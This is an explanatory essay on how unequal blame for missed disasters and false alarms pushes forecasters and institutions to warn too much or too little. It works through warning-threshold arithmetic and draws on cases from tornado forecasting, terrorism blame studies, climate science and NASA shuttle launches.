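# Asymmetric blame: why forecasters and institutions warn too much or too little

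## Misses, false alarms and the point at which to warn

A warning is a statement that something harmful may be about to happen, made while there is still time to act. Weather services, intelligence agencies, volcano observatories and doctors all issue warnings, and more recently so do the companies and researchers who build and study artificial intelligence. They can err by keeping silent before a disaster or by raising a false alarm, and the people who judge them afterwards seldom treat the two errors alike, an imbalance called asymmetric blame. A forecaster who misses a deadly storm may face an inquiry, while one who predicts a storm that never arrives may face minor complaints. In other settings false alarms are punished more severely than misses, and the person who raised one may lose their job.

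People disagree about how asymmetric blame affects warnings. Some think fear of blame for missed disasters produces too many warnings. Others think institutions punish alarm, so warnings come too rarely or too late. A third view is that people who expect blame either way use wording so vague that no outcome could prove them wrong. Still others defend a lean toward warning as what the public should want, because a missed disaster usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Choosing among these views requires a standard for how likely a harm must be before a warning is worth giving, and that standard can't itself depend on blame.

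### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

A decision about whether to warn has four possible outcomes. If the harmful event happens, a warning was a hit and silence was a miss. If it does not happen, a warning was a false alarm and silence was correct. Some errors are unavoidable when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and tends to go with high fluid pressure in the eye. In its simplified version, every eye with a pressure below 10 is healthy and every eye above 40 is diseased, but readings in between come from both, so the doctor has to pick a cut-off. A cut-off of 20 catches 90% of the diseased eyes but wrongly flags 50% of the healthy ones, while a cut-off of 35 flags very few healthy eyes but misses more than half of the diseased ones.

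The doctor could reduce both errors at once by finding a better test, one whose results for healthy and diseased eyes overlap less. Moving the cut-off on the old test reduces one error but increases the other. Signal detection theory, a body of statistics that grew out of work on radar and electronic signals, distinguishes these two changes with a curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of real cases a warner catches against the share of harmless cases they flag. Greater skill raises the curve, while changing the cut-off moves the warner along it.

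Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, apply this picture to analysts who have to tell unstable regimes from stable ones. They imagine two forecasters of equal skill. Forecaster A will put up with many misses to avoid a single false alarm, and Forecaster B will put up with many false alarms to avoid a single miss. A manager who counted only misses would promote B, and one who counted only false alarms would promote A, though neither knows more than the other about which governments will fall. (Tetlock and Mellers suspect that agencies under criticism slide back and forth along the curve in just this way, without ever getting onto a higher one.)

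Their curves are hypothetical, but American tornado warnings provide a real one. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined 31 years of records. The service warned ahead of 70% of tornadoes in 2011, but only about 50% from 2013 to 2016. The share of its warnings that proved false also fell. When Brooks and Correia plotted the years, the later ones lay on roughly the same curve as those just before 2012, but nearer the end where forecasters warn less readily. They infer that forecasters' skill did not change, but that they began to require more evidence before warning, after the 2011 tornadoes were followed by calls for fewer false alarms. In their model, each percentage-point drop in the share of false warnings came with a drop of about two points in the share of tornadoes warned of in advance.

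The inference is not certain. The usual length of a warning dropped from 45 to 30 minutes at the same time, and Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) confirmed the decline in detection in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* but could not determine its cause. However, a shorter warning leaves less time for a tornado to occur, so that change alone should have raised the share of false alarms. The share fell instead, which a stricter threshold explains.

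### The probability at which a warning pays

Where on the curve should a warner stand? Suppose the probability of harm is p. Silence risks a miss, and its expected cost is p × (cost of a miss). A warning risks a false alarm, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). So a warning is worth giving when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Call the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm the cost ratio. Rearranging the inequality gives the warning threshold, the probability above which to warn:

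p* = 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1/10, or 10%. Across ten situations that each have a 10% chance of disaster, one disaster occurs on average. Warning every time produces nine false alarms and never warning produces one miss, so the two policies are equally bad. At any higher probability, warning is better. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms, so doubling both doesn't change it.

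Meteorologists know the same rule in another form, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) describe someone who can pay C for protection against a loss L. That person should pay whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L, so if protection costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%. The two forms agree because the person would pay C even with a perfect forecast of the event. A miss therefore costs L − C more than a hit, which is nine times C in this example.

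Doctors work with thresholds this low. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would start treatment for a blood clot in the lung at a probability of 5 to 10% if an allergy ruled out the definitive test. By the formula, those thresholds imply that they regard an untreated clot as 9 to 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody has calculated it. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal their ratio, or are unaware of it.

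When misses do much more harm than false alarms, most of a good forecaster's warnings will turn out to be wrong. Warnings given at a probability of exactly 10% are false alarms nine times in ten, but they are still worth giving if the cost ratio is above 9. The official target for American tornado warnings allows up to 71% of them to prove false, according to Bewley and colleagues. So false alarms, even many of them, are not in themselves evidence of a mistake.

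Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which covers Canada, describes more warnings than tornadoes as over-warning and treats equal numbers as usually the best result. That is a reasonable way to compare totals, but it ignores how much harm each kind of error does. For an argument about blame, over-warning means warning at a lower probability than the relative harm of false alarms and misses to the public justifies, and under-warning means waiting for a higher probability than it justifies. A service that issues twice as many warnings as there are events could be over-warning or under-warning in this sense.

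The threshold applies to the probability of harm, not the strength of the evidence, and this distinction matters when a danger is rare. Swets and colleagues discuss cracks in aircraft wings. Cracks are so rare that nearly all faint ultrasound signals come from undamaged wings, so grounding planes on such signals would produce an unworkable number of false alarms, even though a missed crack may kill everyone on board. The formula already allows for this, because when cracks are rare enough, the probability of a crack after a faint signal is below even a very low threshold.

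The formula assumes that a warning, once heeded, averts the whole loss and that correct calls incur no loss. If a warning averts only half the loss, a miss forfeits only half as much, and Palmer and Richardson's user should wait for a probability of 20% instead of 10%. If only some people listen, the threshold stays the same, since the rest suffer the same loss with or without the warning. But the threshold does change if a false alarm makes fewer people listen to later warnings, because it then does more harm than one wasted evacuation. The public also has no single cost ratio, since a hospital's differs from a picnic organiser's. These complications change the number that goes into the formula, sometimes by a lot, and people who agree about the probability can still disagree about them.

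### When the warner's costs differ from the public's

The formula also works with the warner's own losses in place of the public's. The blame ratio is the warner's loss from a miss divided by their loss from a false alarm, where losses can be damage to reputation, missed promotion, legal trouble or lost sleep. A warner who considers only these losses will warn when the probability of the event is above 1 / (1 + blame ratio).

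If the public's cost ratio is still 9, the public wants a warning when the risk is at least 10%. A warner with a blame ratio of 49 has a threshold of 1/50, or 2%. In a hundred situations that each carry a 5% risk, this person warns every time and produces 95 false alarms on average. Staying silent would have led to an average of five misses, which are as bad for the public as 45 false alarms, so the extra caution roughly doubles the harm to the public.

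Another warner's superiors punish both errors equally, so the blame ratio is 1 and the threshold for warning is 50%. This is the more damaging of the two arrangements in this example, though it sounds fair. In a hundred situations that each carry a 30% risk, this warner says nothing, and 30 disasters arrive without notice. They do the public as much harm as 270 false alarms, whereas warning every time would have produced only 70.

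Unequal blame distorts warnings only when the blame ratio differs from the cost ratio. If both ratios are 9, a warner is blamed nine times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, but still warns exactly when the public would wish. Evidence that misses bring more blame than false alarms therefore doesn't show that blame causes over-warning without an estimate of how much harm each error does to everyone else. That estimate is often disputed, since a defender of the low threshold will assign more harm to a miss.

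Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, show how much the best warning policy can depend on whose losses are counted. They invented two tables of losses, one for an ordinary user of rain warnings and one for a forecaster who dreads embarrassment, and applied both to the same forecasts for the English county of Devon. Both tables set the loss from giving no warning before the heaviest rain at 100. The loss from a red warning, the highest level, before little or no rain is 25 for the user and 70 for the forecaster. The best policy under the user's losses was to issue a red warning at the top three of eight forecast levels, while under the forecaster's it was never to issue one. Information and skill were identical in the two cases, so the difference came entirely from the losses. These were hypothetical and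 are not evidence of how real forecasters behave.

### Moving the threshold and misstating the probability

Blame can make a forecaster warn too much or too little by changing either the threshold at which she warns or the probability she states. Suppose she believes the chance of a flood is 5%. If she tells people to evacuate and says that the chance is 5%, she has used a low threshold, and a listener with other priorities can disregard her advice. If she says the chance is 30%, she has misstated the probability, and a listener who would sensibly act at 10% now acts by mistake, with no way of knowing it. Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence agencies to keep probabilities separate from value judgments for much the same reason, since people who disagree about which error is worse can still use the same estimate.

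Calibration tests for misstated probabilities by comparing the probabilities someone states with how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Most professionals are not well calibrated: Tetlock and Mellers list physicians, lawyers and political scientists among the overconfident, and name meteorologists and racetrack handicappers as two of the few groups with good calibration.

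Calibration is a limited test of whether blame has influenced a warning. It cannot reveal a shifted threshold, because a siren does not give a probability. Bad calibration also does not reveal a motive, since an exaggerated forecast can come from technical error. Economou and colleagues tested the raw output of 51 runs of a weather model, each from slightly different starting conditions, by treating the share of runs with heavy rain as the probability of heavy rain. The result overstated the chance of the heaviest category, even though a computer model has no reputation to protect. Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. Someone who gave the long-run average chance of rain every day would be well calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

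### What a biased warner still tells a listener

A source with an incentive to warn can still deserve attention, although people often conclude that it doesn't. The value of its warnings as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the source warns when danger is real than when it is not.

Suppose a source warns in 90% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a listener initially puts the probability of danger at 10%. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The source warns in 90 of the dangerous cases and 540 of the safe ones, so a warning raises the probability to 90 out of 630, about 14%. It stays silent in 10 dangerous cases and 360 safe ones, so silence lowers the probability to 10 out of 370, about 3%. The warning changes the listener's estimate only slightly, but silence is quite reassuring. If the listener's threshold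 for acting is 10%, even this source determines the decision, because a warning puts the probability above the threshold and silence puts it below.

A reluctant warner has the opposite effect. If a source warns in only 40% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, its alarm raises the same 10% probability of danger to about 31%, while its silence lowers it only to 7%. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) argues more generally that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that neutral advice cannot. The argument builds on a model of political advice that Calvert published in 1985 as *The value of biased information*.

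All this requires the listener to know roughly how biased the source is. A listener who mistook the first source for a careful one, which warns in 90% of dangerous cases but only 10% of safe ones, would put the chance of danger after a warning at 50% instead of 14%. A listener can learn a rain forecaster's habits in a season or two, but the whole record for wars or eruptions may be only a handful of cases, so the listener has to guess the bias from what the warner stands to lose.

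## The case that blame for misses produces too many warnings

A disaster that strikes without warning leaves victims, and often leads to an inquiry into who should have warned them. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, prosecutors even charged scientists who had advised on the danger. A false alarm can be expensive too, but the cost is spread across many people. If a needless evacuation costs 100,000 households $100 each, the public loses $10 million, but no household loses enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

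This difference is the basis of the argument that blame produces too many warnings. If warners receive almost no blame for false alarms, the blame ratio is enormous and they will warn even when the probability of the event is close to zero. This can happen even if people don't blame misses too harshly, as long as they forgive false alarms so easily that the warner bears little of the $10 million.

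In an NPR report aired four days after Hurricane Irene struck the United States in 2011, the psychologist Peter McGraw described the temptation to exaggerate a threat. Officials could match their advice to the odds, he said, or they could "present the worst possible case that people might face." If the storm turned out weaker, he said, some people might complain of hype, but they would be far angrier if officials had told them it was safe to stay and they had lost their homes.

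Some false alarms never come to light. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that officials and firms put too much effort into avoiding the errors that others will notice and blame them for. One of their examples is an official who worries more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining people needlessly. The new crime is public, but nobody can learn what a detained person would have done if free. Officials can likewise always say that a terrorism alert scared the attackers off, whereas everyone can see when a predicted storm never comes. The argument should therefore be strongest where taking a precaution makes it hard to tell whether it was needed.

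### Blame avoidance

Political scientists have a general theory of such behaviour. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. People who issue warnings have even less credit to claim than most officials. Even when a warning saves lives, the disaster still happens, and few voters notice the deaths that the warning prevented.

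In *The Blame Game*, Hood describes how officials avoid blame through the way they present events, the way they design organisations and the routines they have their staff follow. A low warning threshold can be one of those routines. If the rules require an alert whenever a river gauge passes a certain mark, the duty officer can say afterwards that they followed procedure. Weaver also noticed that politicians who fear blame give up discretion, even when keeping it might have earned them credit.

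In the 1990s, during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, Conservative ministers in Britain made rash statements about the safety of beef, and some of them took the blame when the danger proved real. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, recounts that the Labour government that followed banned the sale of beef on the bone because it was anxious to avoid the same fate. Public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it took effect, and people who defied it became martyrs. The Labour ministers had misjudged how much blame the ban itself would bring, because warners act on the blame they expect, which may be quite different from the blame they would get.

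In theory, fear of blame can also lead officials to warn less. Weaver's strategies include keeping a problem off the agenda, which means fewer warnings, and passing the decision to somebody else. There is also less evidence that blame motivates officials than the popularity of the idea suggests. *On credit and blame*, a research note in *Policy Sciences*, observes that analysts often use blame to explain what policymakers do but have seldom studied it.

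### Why errors look worse afterwards

Psychologists have identified two biases that make people judge a forecaster harshly after a miss. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested it in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) with a story about a city deciding whether to pay people to tend a bridge through the winter in case of a flood. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), only 24% of participants who considered the decision in advance wanted the city to hire the tenders. Among those who judged the city as jurors would, after learning that a flood had caused an accident, 56.9% said it should have hired them. This second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been.

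Outcome bias can occur even when people know exactly what the decision maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the information the decision maker had, but they still rated that person's thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when the outcome was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found the same bias.

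Both biases also work against false alarms, so neither explains by itself why people would blame misses more. When a storm fails to arrive, people think it was less likely than it really was, and the warning looks foolish. The asymmetry must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is the size of the harm. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) cites a classic experiment by Walster in which people blamed a driver more when an accident had worse consequences, although the driver had done the same thing. A miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm, so it should attract more blame even if people are equally biased in judging both.

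### How people assign blame for terrorist attacks

McGraw and colleagues then tested whether the likelihood of a disaster affects blame for failing to prevent it. They began by asking 60 undergraduates how the Department of Homeland Security should budget for preventing terrorist attacks. Fifty-five percent wanted the department to balance the likelihood of each attack against its consequences, and almost none wanted it to concentrate on the attacks for which the public would blame it most.

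In the first main study, 111 Princeton students imagined attacks on six landmarks, such as the Brooklyn Bridge, and said how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent them. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame averaged 3.50 for attacks with a hijacked airliner, 3.04 for a rocket launcher and 2.90 for a truck bomb, although the death toll did not depend on the method. The students later rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack, on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated truck bombs the most likely, at 4.70, compared with 3.69 for airliners. Students who rated a method as more likely blamed the government hardly any more for it, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

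Professional training did not make people pay much more attention to likelihood. The second study surveyed 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom weigh risks for a living. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 kinds of attack, others rated how likely each was, and then everyone rated how much budget priority each deserved. On average, priority had a correlation of 0.63 with blame but only 0.23 with likelihood. Among analysts with a doctorate and at least ten years' experience, the figures were 0.73 and 0.20.

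The third study looked for factors that correlate with blame. McGraw and colleagues showed 115 adults 12 attacks based on government planning scenarios, from a cyberattack to a nuclear bomb. Five groups of about 23 people each rated the attacks on one measure: blame, severity, how upsetting the attack would be, likelihood or budget priority. Across the 12 attacks, average blame had a correlation of 0.91 with both severity and how upsetting the attack would be. Its correlation with likelihood was −0.38, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few attacks.

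The researchers also tested whether people would blame more fairly if they were told which attacks were more likely. They had 180 adults rate the same 12 attacks and gave half of them a ranking from most to least likely. They attributed the ranking to experts, but it came from the ratings of 20 people like the participants. Those who saw the ranking gave higher budget priority to the attacks ranked as more likely, and the correlation rose from about zero to 0.67. The correlation between likelihood and blame stayed at about zero.

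That last result is suggestive but weaker than it sounds. Only about 18 people made each kind of rating under each condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on blame. A ranking also doesn't show the absolute risk. The attack ranked twelfth might have had a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion, and only the smaller figure would clearly excuse a government that had done nothing. All the attacks were imaginary, and McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey policymakers or examine their decisions. They also didn't ask how much people would blame the government for a needless alert, so they measured only one of the two quantities in the blame ratio.

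### How visitors graded wrong weather forecasts

In *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) collected reactions to both kinds of error at two open days of the German weather service, in Offenbach in September 2024 and in Hamburg in June 2025. They asked visitors to imagine planning an outing, with each poster showing a forecast and the actual weather. Visitors then graded the forecast by ballot on the German school scale, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

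The eight cases formed four pairs. In one case of each pair, the visitor cancelled the outing and the weather turned out better than forecast, an apparent false alarm. In the other, the visitor kept or adapted the plan and the weather turned out worse than forecast, an apparent miss. The average grades were as follows.

| What was wrong in the forecast | Apparent false alarm | Apparent miss |
|---|---|---|
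| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Persistence (steady or intermittent rain) | 3.46 | 4.35 |
| Average of the four | 3.36 | 3.85 |

Misses received the worse grade in every pair, though the difference in grades was tiny in the pair about timing. Sauter and Wapler suspect that some visitors did not regard the timing case as a miss, because the imaginary hikers got back to their car just as the hail began.

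The voters had chosen to spend a day at a weather service, so they were not a random sample of Germans. Visitors at each event saw the cases in a fixed order, so a grade may partly reflect a comparison with the previous poster. The ballot boxes collected 1,424 votes, but there is no record of how many people cast them, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance. Four of the cases appeared at both events, and the average grade for each differed by at most 0.34 between events, which is mildly reassuring.

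Using these grades as evidence about blame has a more basic problem. Visitors graded forecasts that had affected their own imagined plans, so the grades may show how bad each error would have been for them. Getting soaked may be worse than cancelling an outing for nothing. If so, the survey measured something closer to how much worse a miss is for the public than a false alarm, and forecasters should take that into account.

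### From harsher blame to over-warning

Even if the public blames misses more than false alarms, forecasters and institutions will warn too much as a result only if that blame reaches them. The ratio of the blame they face for a miss to the blame they face for a false alarm must also be higher than the ratio of the harm a miss does to the public to the harm a false alarm does.

The first condition is plausible, at least for civil servants. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, research by Nielsen and Moynihan found that elected officials became more willing to hold public managers responsible when they saw data showing poor performance, but not when the data showed good performance. So a minister under attack for a missed flood will probably pass some of the blame to the people who write the warnings. But false alarms can count as poor performance too,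 and American tornado forecasters have an official target for limiting them.

The studies do not establish the second condition. If we measure displeasure by how far the German grades fall from a perfect 1, a miss scores 2.85 and a false alarm 2.36, a ratio of about 1.2. A forecaster who faced blame in that proportion would not warn of rain until it was about 45% likely. If a soaking is twice as bad as a needless cancellation, the right threshold is 33%, so this forecaster would warn too little. School grades can't really support such arithmetic, but they can't support the claim that forecasters warn too much either.

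An official who expects equal blame for every miss, however improbable, still has to consider how probable each miss is, because an attack that never happens brings no blame. So it doesn't follow that officials will neglect likelihood because the public does, which is what McGraw and colleagues fear. In their first study, hijacked airliners attracted about a fifth more blame than truck bombs, but the students rated truck bombs about a quarter more likely. An official who multiplied the two ratings would still rank truck bombs slightly higher, but the scales are too crude for such a small difference to be conclusive.

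A bigger problem is that blame may not grow in proportion to harm. In the Princeton study, half of the students read that each attack would kill about 50 people and the other half read that it would kill about 300, but both groups blamed the government about equally. The later studies found that people do assign more blame for worse attacks when they can compare them, but a correlation doesn't show that blame rises as fast as harm. Blame also has a limit, since an official can lose their job only once.

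Suppose an official would find losing their job over a missed flood 100 times as bad as facing complaints about a needless evacuation. They will then order an evacuation whenever the chance of a flood is above about 1%. If an evacuation costs the public $10 million and a missed flood costs it $200 million, the right threshold is nearly 5%, so the official warns too often. If a missed flood would cost $20 billion, the right threshold is about 0.05%, so the official warns far too rarely, even though their fear of blame hasn't changed.

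## The case that institutions punish alarm and so warn too little

People often won't trace a failure to warn back to whoever kept quiet, although the argument that blame produces too many warnings assumes they will. A false alarm embarrasses a particular person within days, but a disaster that someone failed to mention may never happen, may happen after they have changed jobs, or may embarrass a dozen colleagues who also said nothing.

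These possibilities can change an official's threshold a great deal. If the blame for a missed flood would be 50 times as bad for an official as the blame for a needless evacuation, the official would warn at a probability of about 2%. But if the official has only an even chance of still being in post when the flood comes, and would share the blame equally with four others, a miss is only five times as bad for them as a false alarm, and their threshold rises to about 17%. If a missed flood is nine times as bad for the public as a needless evacuation, the public wants a warning at 10%. The official now warns too little, even though the public is no more forgiving of missed floods than before.

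People who hold this view also expect intelligence agencies to be reluctant to warn when critics accuse them of raising false alarms, and some AI researchers to keep their worries to themselves.

### Why being wrong alone is worse

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) used a model to show that company managers who care about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore what they know themselves. They may do so because managers who make the same mistake share the blame. The same reasoning applies to warnings.

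In a simple example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, speak in turn. Each may be able or not, and neither knows which. Able forecasters see real signs of danger or safety, and tend to see the same ones because they are observing the same situation, while the others see only noise. Afterwards, employers compare what each forecaster said with what happened and revise their opinion of who is able. The forecasters care only about that opinion.

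Suppose half of all forecasters are able, that the able ones all see the same sign, which is right 80% of the time, and that the rest might as well toss a coin. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that danger and safety are equally likely at the start. If employers assume that both forecasters report honestly, this is how likely they will think it that Ben is able:

| | Ben agreed with Ana | Ben disagreed with Ana |
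|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 65% | 53% |
| Ben was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Ben's reputation starts at 50%. Being wrong alone would ruin it, but being wrong along with Ana would hardly hurt it. Suppose Ana has said that all is well and Ben sees a sign of danger. The two signs cancel out, so danger is still 50% likely. On average, Ben's reputation will be 33% if he warns and about 56% if he agrees with Ana, so he agrees. Even if employers realise that he would have agreed anyway and learn nothing from it, his reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. The public hears two reassurances but learns something only from Ana's.

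However, the model is symmetrical. If Ana had warned of danger, Ben would have ignored a sign of safety and repeated her warning. Herding makes a group stick to whatever its members have already said, so it produces under-warning only when the accepted view is that nothing is wrong, which is usually the case before a rare disaster.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) gave another reason to expect silence about rare dangers. They showed that forecasters can herd even if able ones do not tend to see the same signs, as long as one outcome looks more likely beforehand. In a symmetrical version of the model, even the first forecaster to speak will report a sign of danger only if it makes danger more likely than not. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and a forecaster's signs are right 80% of the time. A sign of danger raises the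 probability to about 17%. A public with a cost ratio of 9 would want to know, but the disaster still probably won't happen, so a forecaster who warned of it would probably look incompetent. Wanting to seem accurate therefore sets the threshold for warning at 50%, as equal blame for both errors would.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, gives this some support. People with a reputation to protect were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but two other patterns in their behaviour did not fit it.

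### When forecasters exaggerate instead

Forecasters who give a number can skew it instead of keeping quiet. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show that ambition can lead forecasters to skew the number in either direction.

Suppose everyone expects a river to peak at 2 metres, but a forecaster's own readings indicate 6. If the two sources are equally reliable, her best estimate is 4. She wants clients to think her readings are accurate, so she would like them to believe the readings indicated about 4, where she expects the river to peak. An honest forecaster whose readings indicated 4 would predict 3, halfway between 2 and 4, so she predicts 3. In general, if an honest forecast would give her readings a weight of w, her actual forecast gives them a weight of w², which brings it closer to what everyone already expected.

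This trick works only on clients who take the forecast at face value. If they know what she is doing, they will correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become less precise instead of biased, and may be little more than "high" or "low."

A contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins has the opposite effect. Most entrants stay fairly close to the 2 metres that everyone expected, so someone who correctly forecasts a level far from 2 metres shares the prize with fewer rivals. If the forecaster goes a little beyond her best estimate, she hardly reduces her chance of being right but has noticeably fewer rivals. In a large contest where everyone reasons this way, she predicts about 4.5 metres.

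Whether a forecaster is too cautious or exaggerates depends mainly on how people judge her. If they use each forecast and its outcome to work out how good her information was, she has a reason to be cautious. If they remember only the most accurate forecaster, she has a reason to exaggerate. If they commit in advance to judging her only by the size of her error, she does best by forecasting honestly. A forecaster who knows her own ability may also exaggerate to show it off, because able forecasters have more reason to depart from the consensus. That could explain Lamont's finding, cited by Ottaviani and Sørensen, that older economic forecasters stray further from the consensus.

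The evidence from finance mostly points to exaggeration. Studies find that analysts' forecasts tend to be too extreme, whether high or low, as the contest model predicts, so guarding a reputation does not always make forecasters timid. But few officials who issue warnings are in a contest like that. A commentator who alone predicts a crash may become famous, while the duty scientist at a volcano observatory gains little from being the only one to predict an eruption and could lose a career if it never comes. The models therefore suggest that institutions warn too little and that forecasters outside them exaggerate.

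### Climate scientists

In 2006, a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged the NASA climate scientist James Hansen to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. Hansen could not immediately think of one, although scientists had told him in private that they were deeply concerned. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) blames this public silence on pressure to be cautious. In 1978, the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and that cautious scientists seemed to win more funding. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy criticised it and reversed a decision to fund his research. He thought that scientists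 worried more about crying wolf than about "fiddling while Rome burns" because the danger of crying wolf was more immediate, but he admitted that he could not prove any of this.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that had compared past predictions with outcomes. Most of the predictions came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

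| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Temperature, first IPCC report (1990) | Lower than predicted |
| Temperature, the next three reports taken together | In line with predictions |
| Sea level, first report | Below the middle of the predicted range |
| Sea level, third report (2001): a rise of less than 2 mm a year | A rise of 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Arctic summer sea ice, models used in the fourth report (2007) | Less ice by 2007 than in the worst case |

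Apart from the first report, the errors were mostly underestimates. Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama." But their evidence covered only a few quantities over fairly short periods, and the clearest underestimates involve melting ice, which climate models represented poorly. A model that leaves out fast-moving glaciers will underestimate sea-level rise even if nobody fears blame.

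In 2007 the IPCC deliberately left any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea out of its projected rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, because its models could not predict it, and added a caveat. Several of the report's authors later defended this as the best judgment possible at the time. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely rise under very high emissions at 63 to 101 centimetres, which suggests that the earlier range was too low. Hansen appears to have overestimated the rise. He thought it nearly certain that continued growth in emissions would raise the sea by several metres on the scale of a century. In his example, the ice sheets added 1 centimetre in one decade and the amount doubled every decade after that, for a total of about 5 metres by 2095. In 2021 the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, but considered it outside the likely range. Hansen's supporters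 could reply that the later report is too reticent as well.

Poor models can't explain everything that Brysse and colleagues found. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's report. If he was right, the scientists had understated what they believed rather than just waiting for more evidence.

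They also describe an agency that openly raised its threshold for issuing warnings after a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because its scientists had found high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused people at NASA of wanting to create panic, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell." An Arctic hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form in 2011.

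The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence that scientists are reticent "weak tea." He pointed out that some scientists had made dramatic predictions, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and that critics like him had objected because the physics was poor, not because they disliked drama. He also complained that the theory is hard to refute, since reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent. In the comments, a scientist signing as Stefan replied that dramatic predictions were the exception, and that making them risked ridicule, public attacks and a loss of credibility.

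Even if scientists understate dangers, blame may not be the main reason. Brysse and colleagues think outside attacks have some effect, but they consider scientists' own belief that good science is restrained and unemotional more important. A scientist who believes that will demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, even if nobody would punish a false alarm.

### Engineers at NASA

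Engineers usually need their managers to pass a warning on. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that NASA normally made contractors prove a launch was safe, but that night his team had to prove it was unsafe.

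Seventeen years later, a piece of foam hit the wing of *Columbia* during its launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling this wrong and "bordering on irresponsible," but he never sent it. *Columbia* broke up on its return on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board found that engineers again had to prove the shuttle was unsafe. Requiring proof of danger puts the warning threshold close to 100%, which makes no sense when a miss can kill a crew and a false alarm means a delay or a few photographs.

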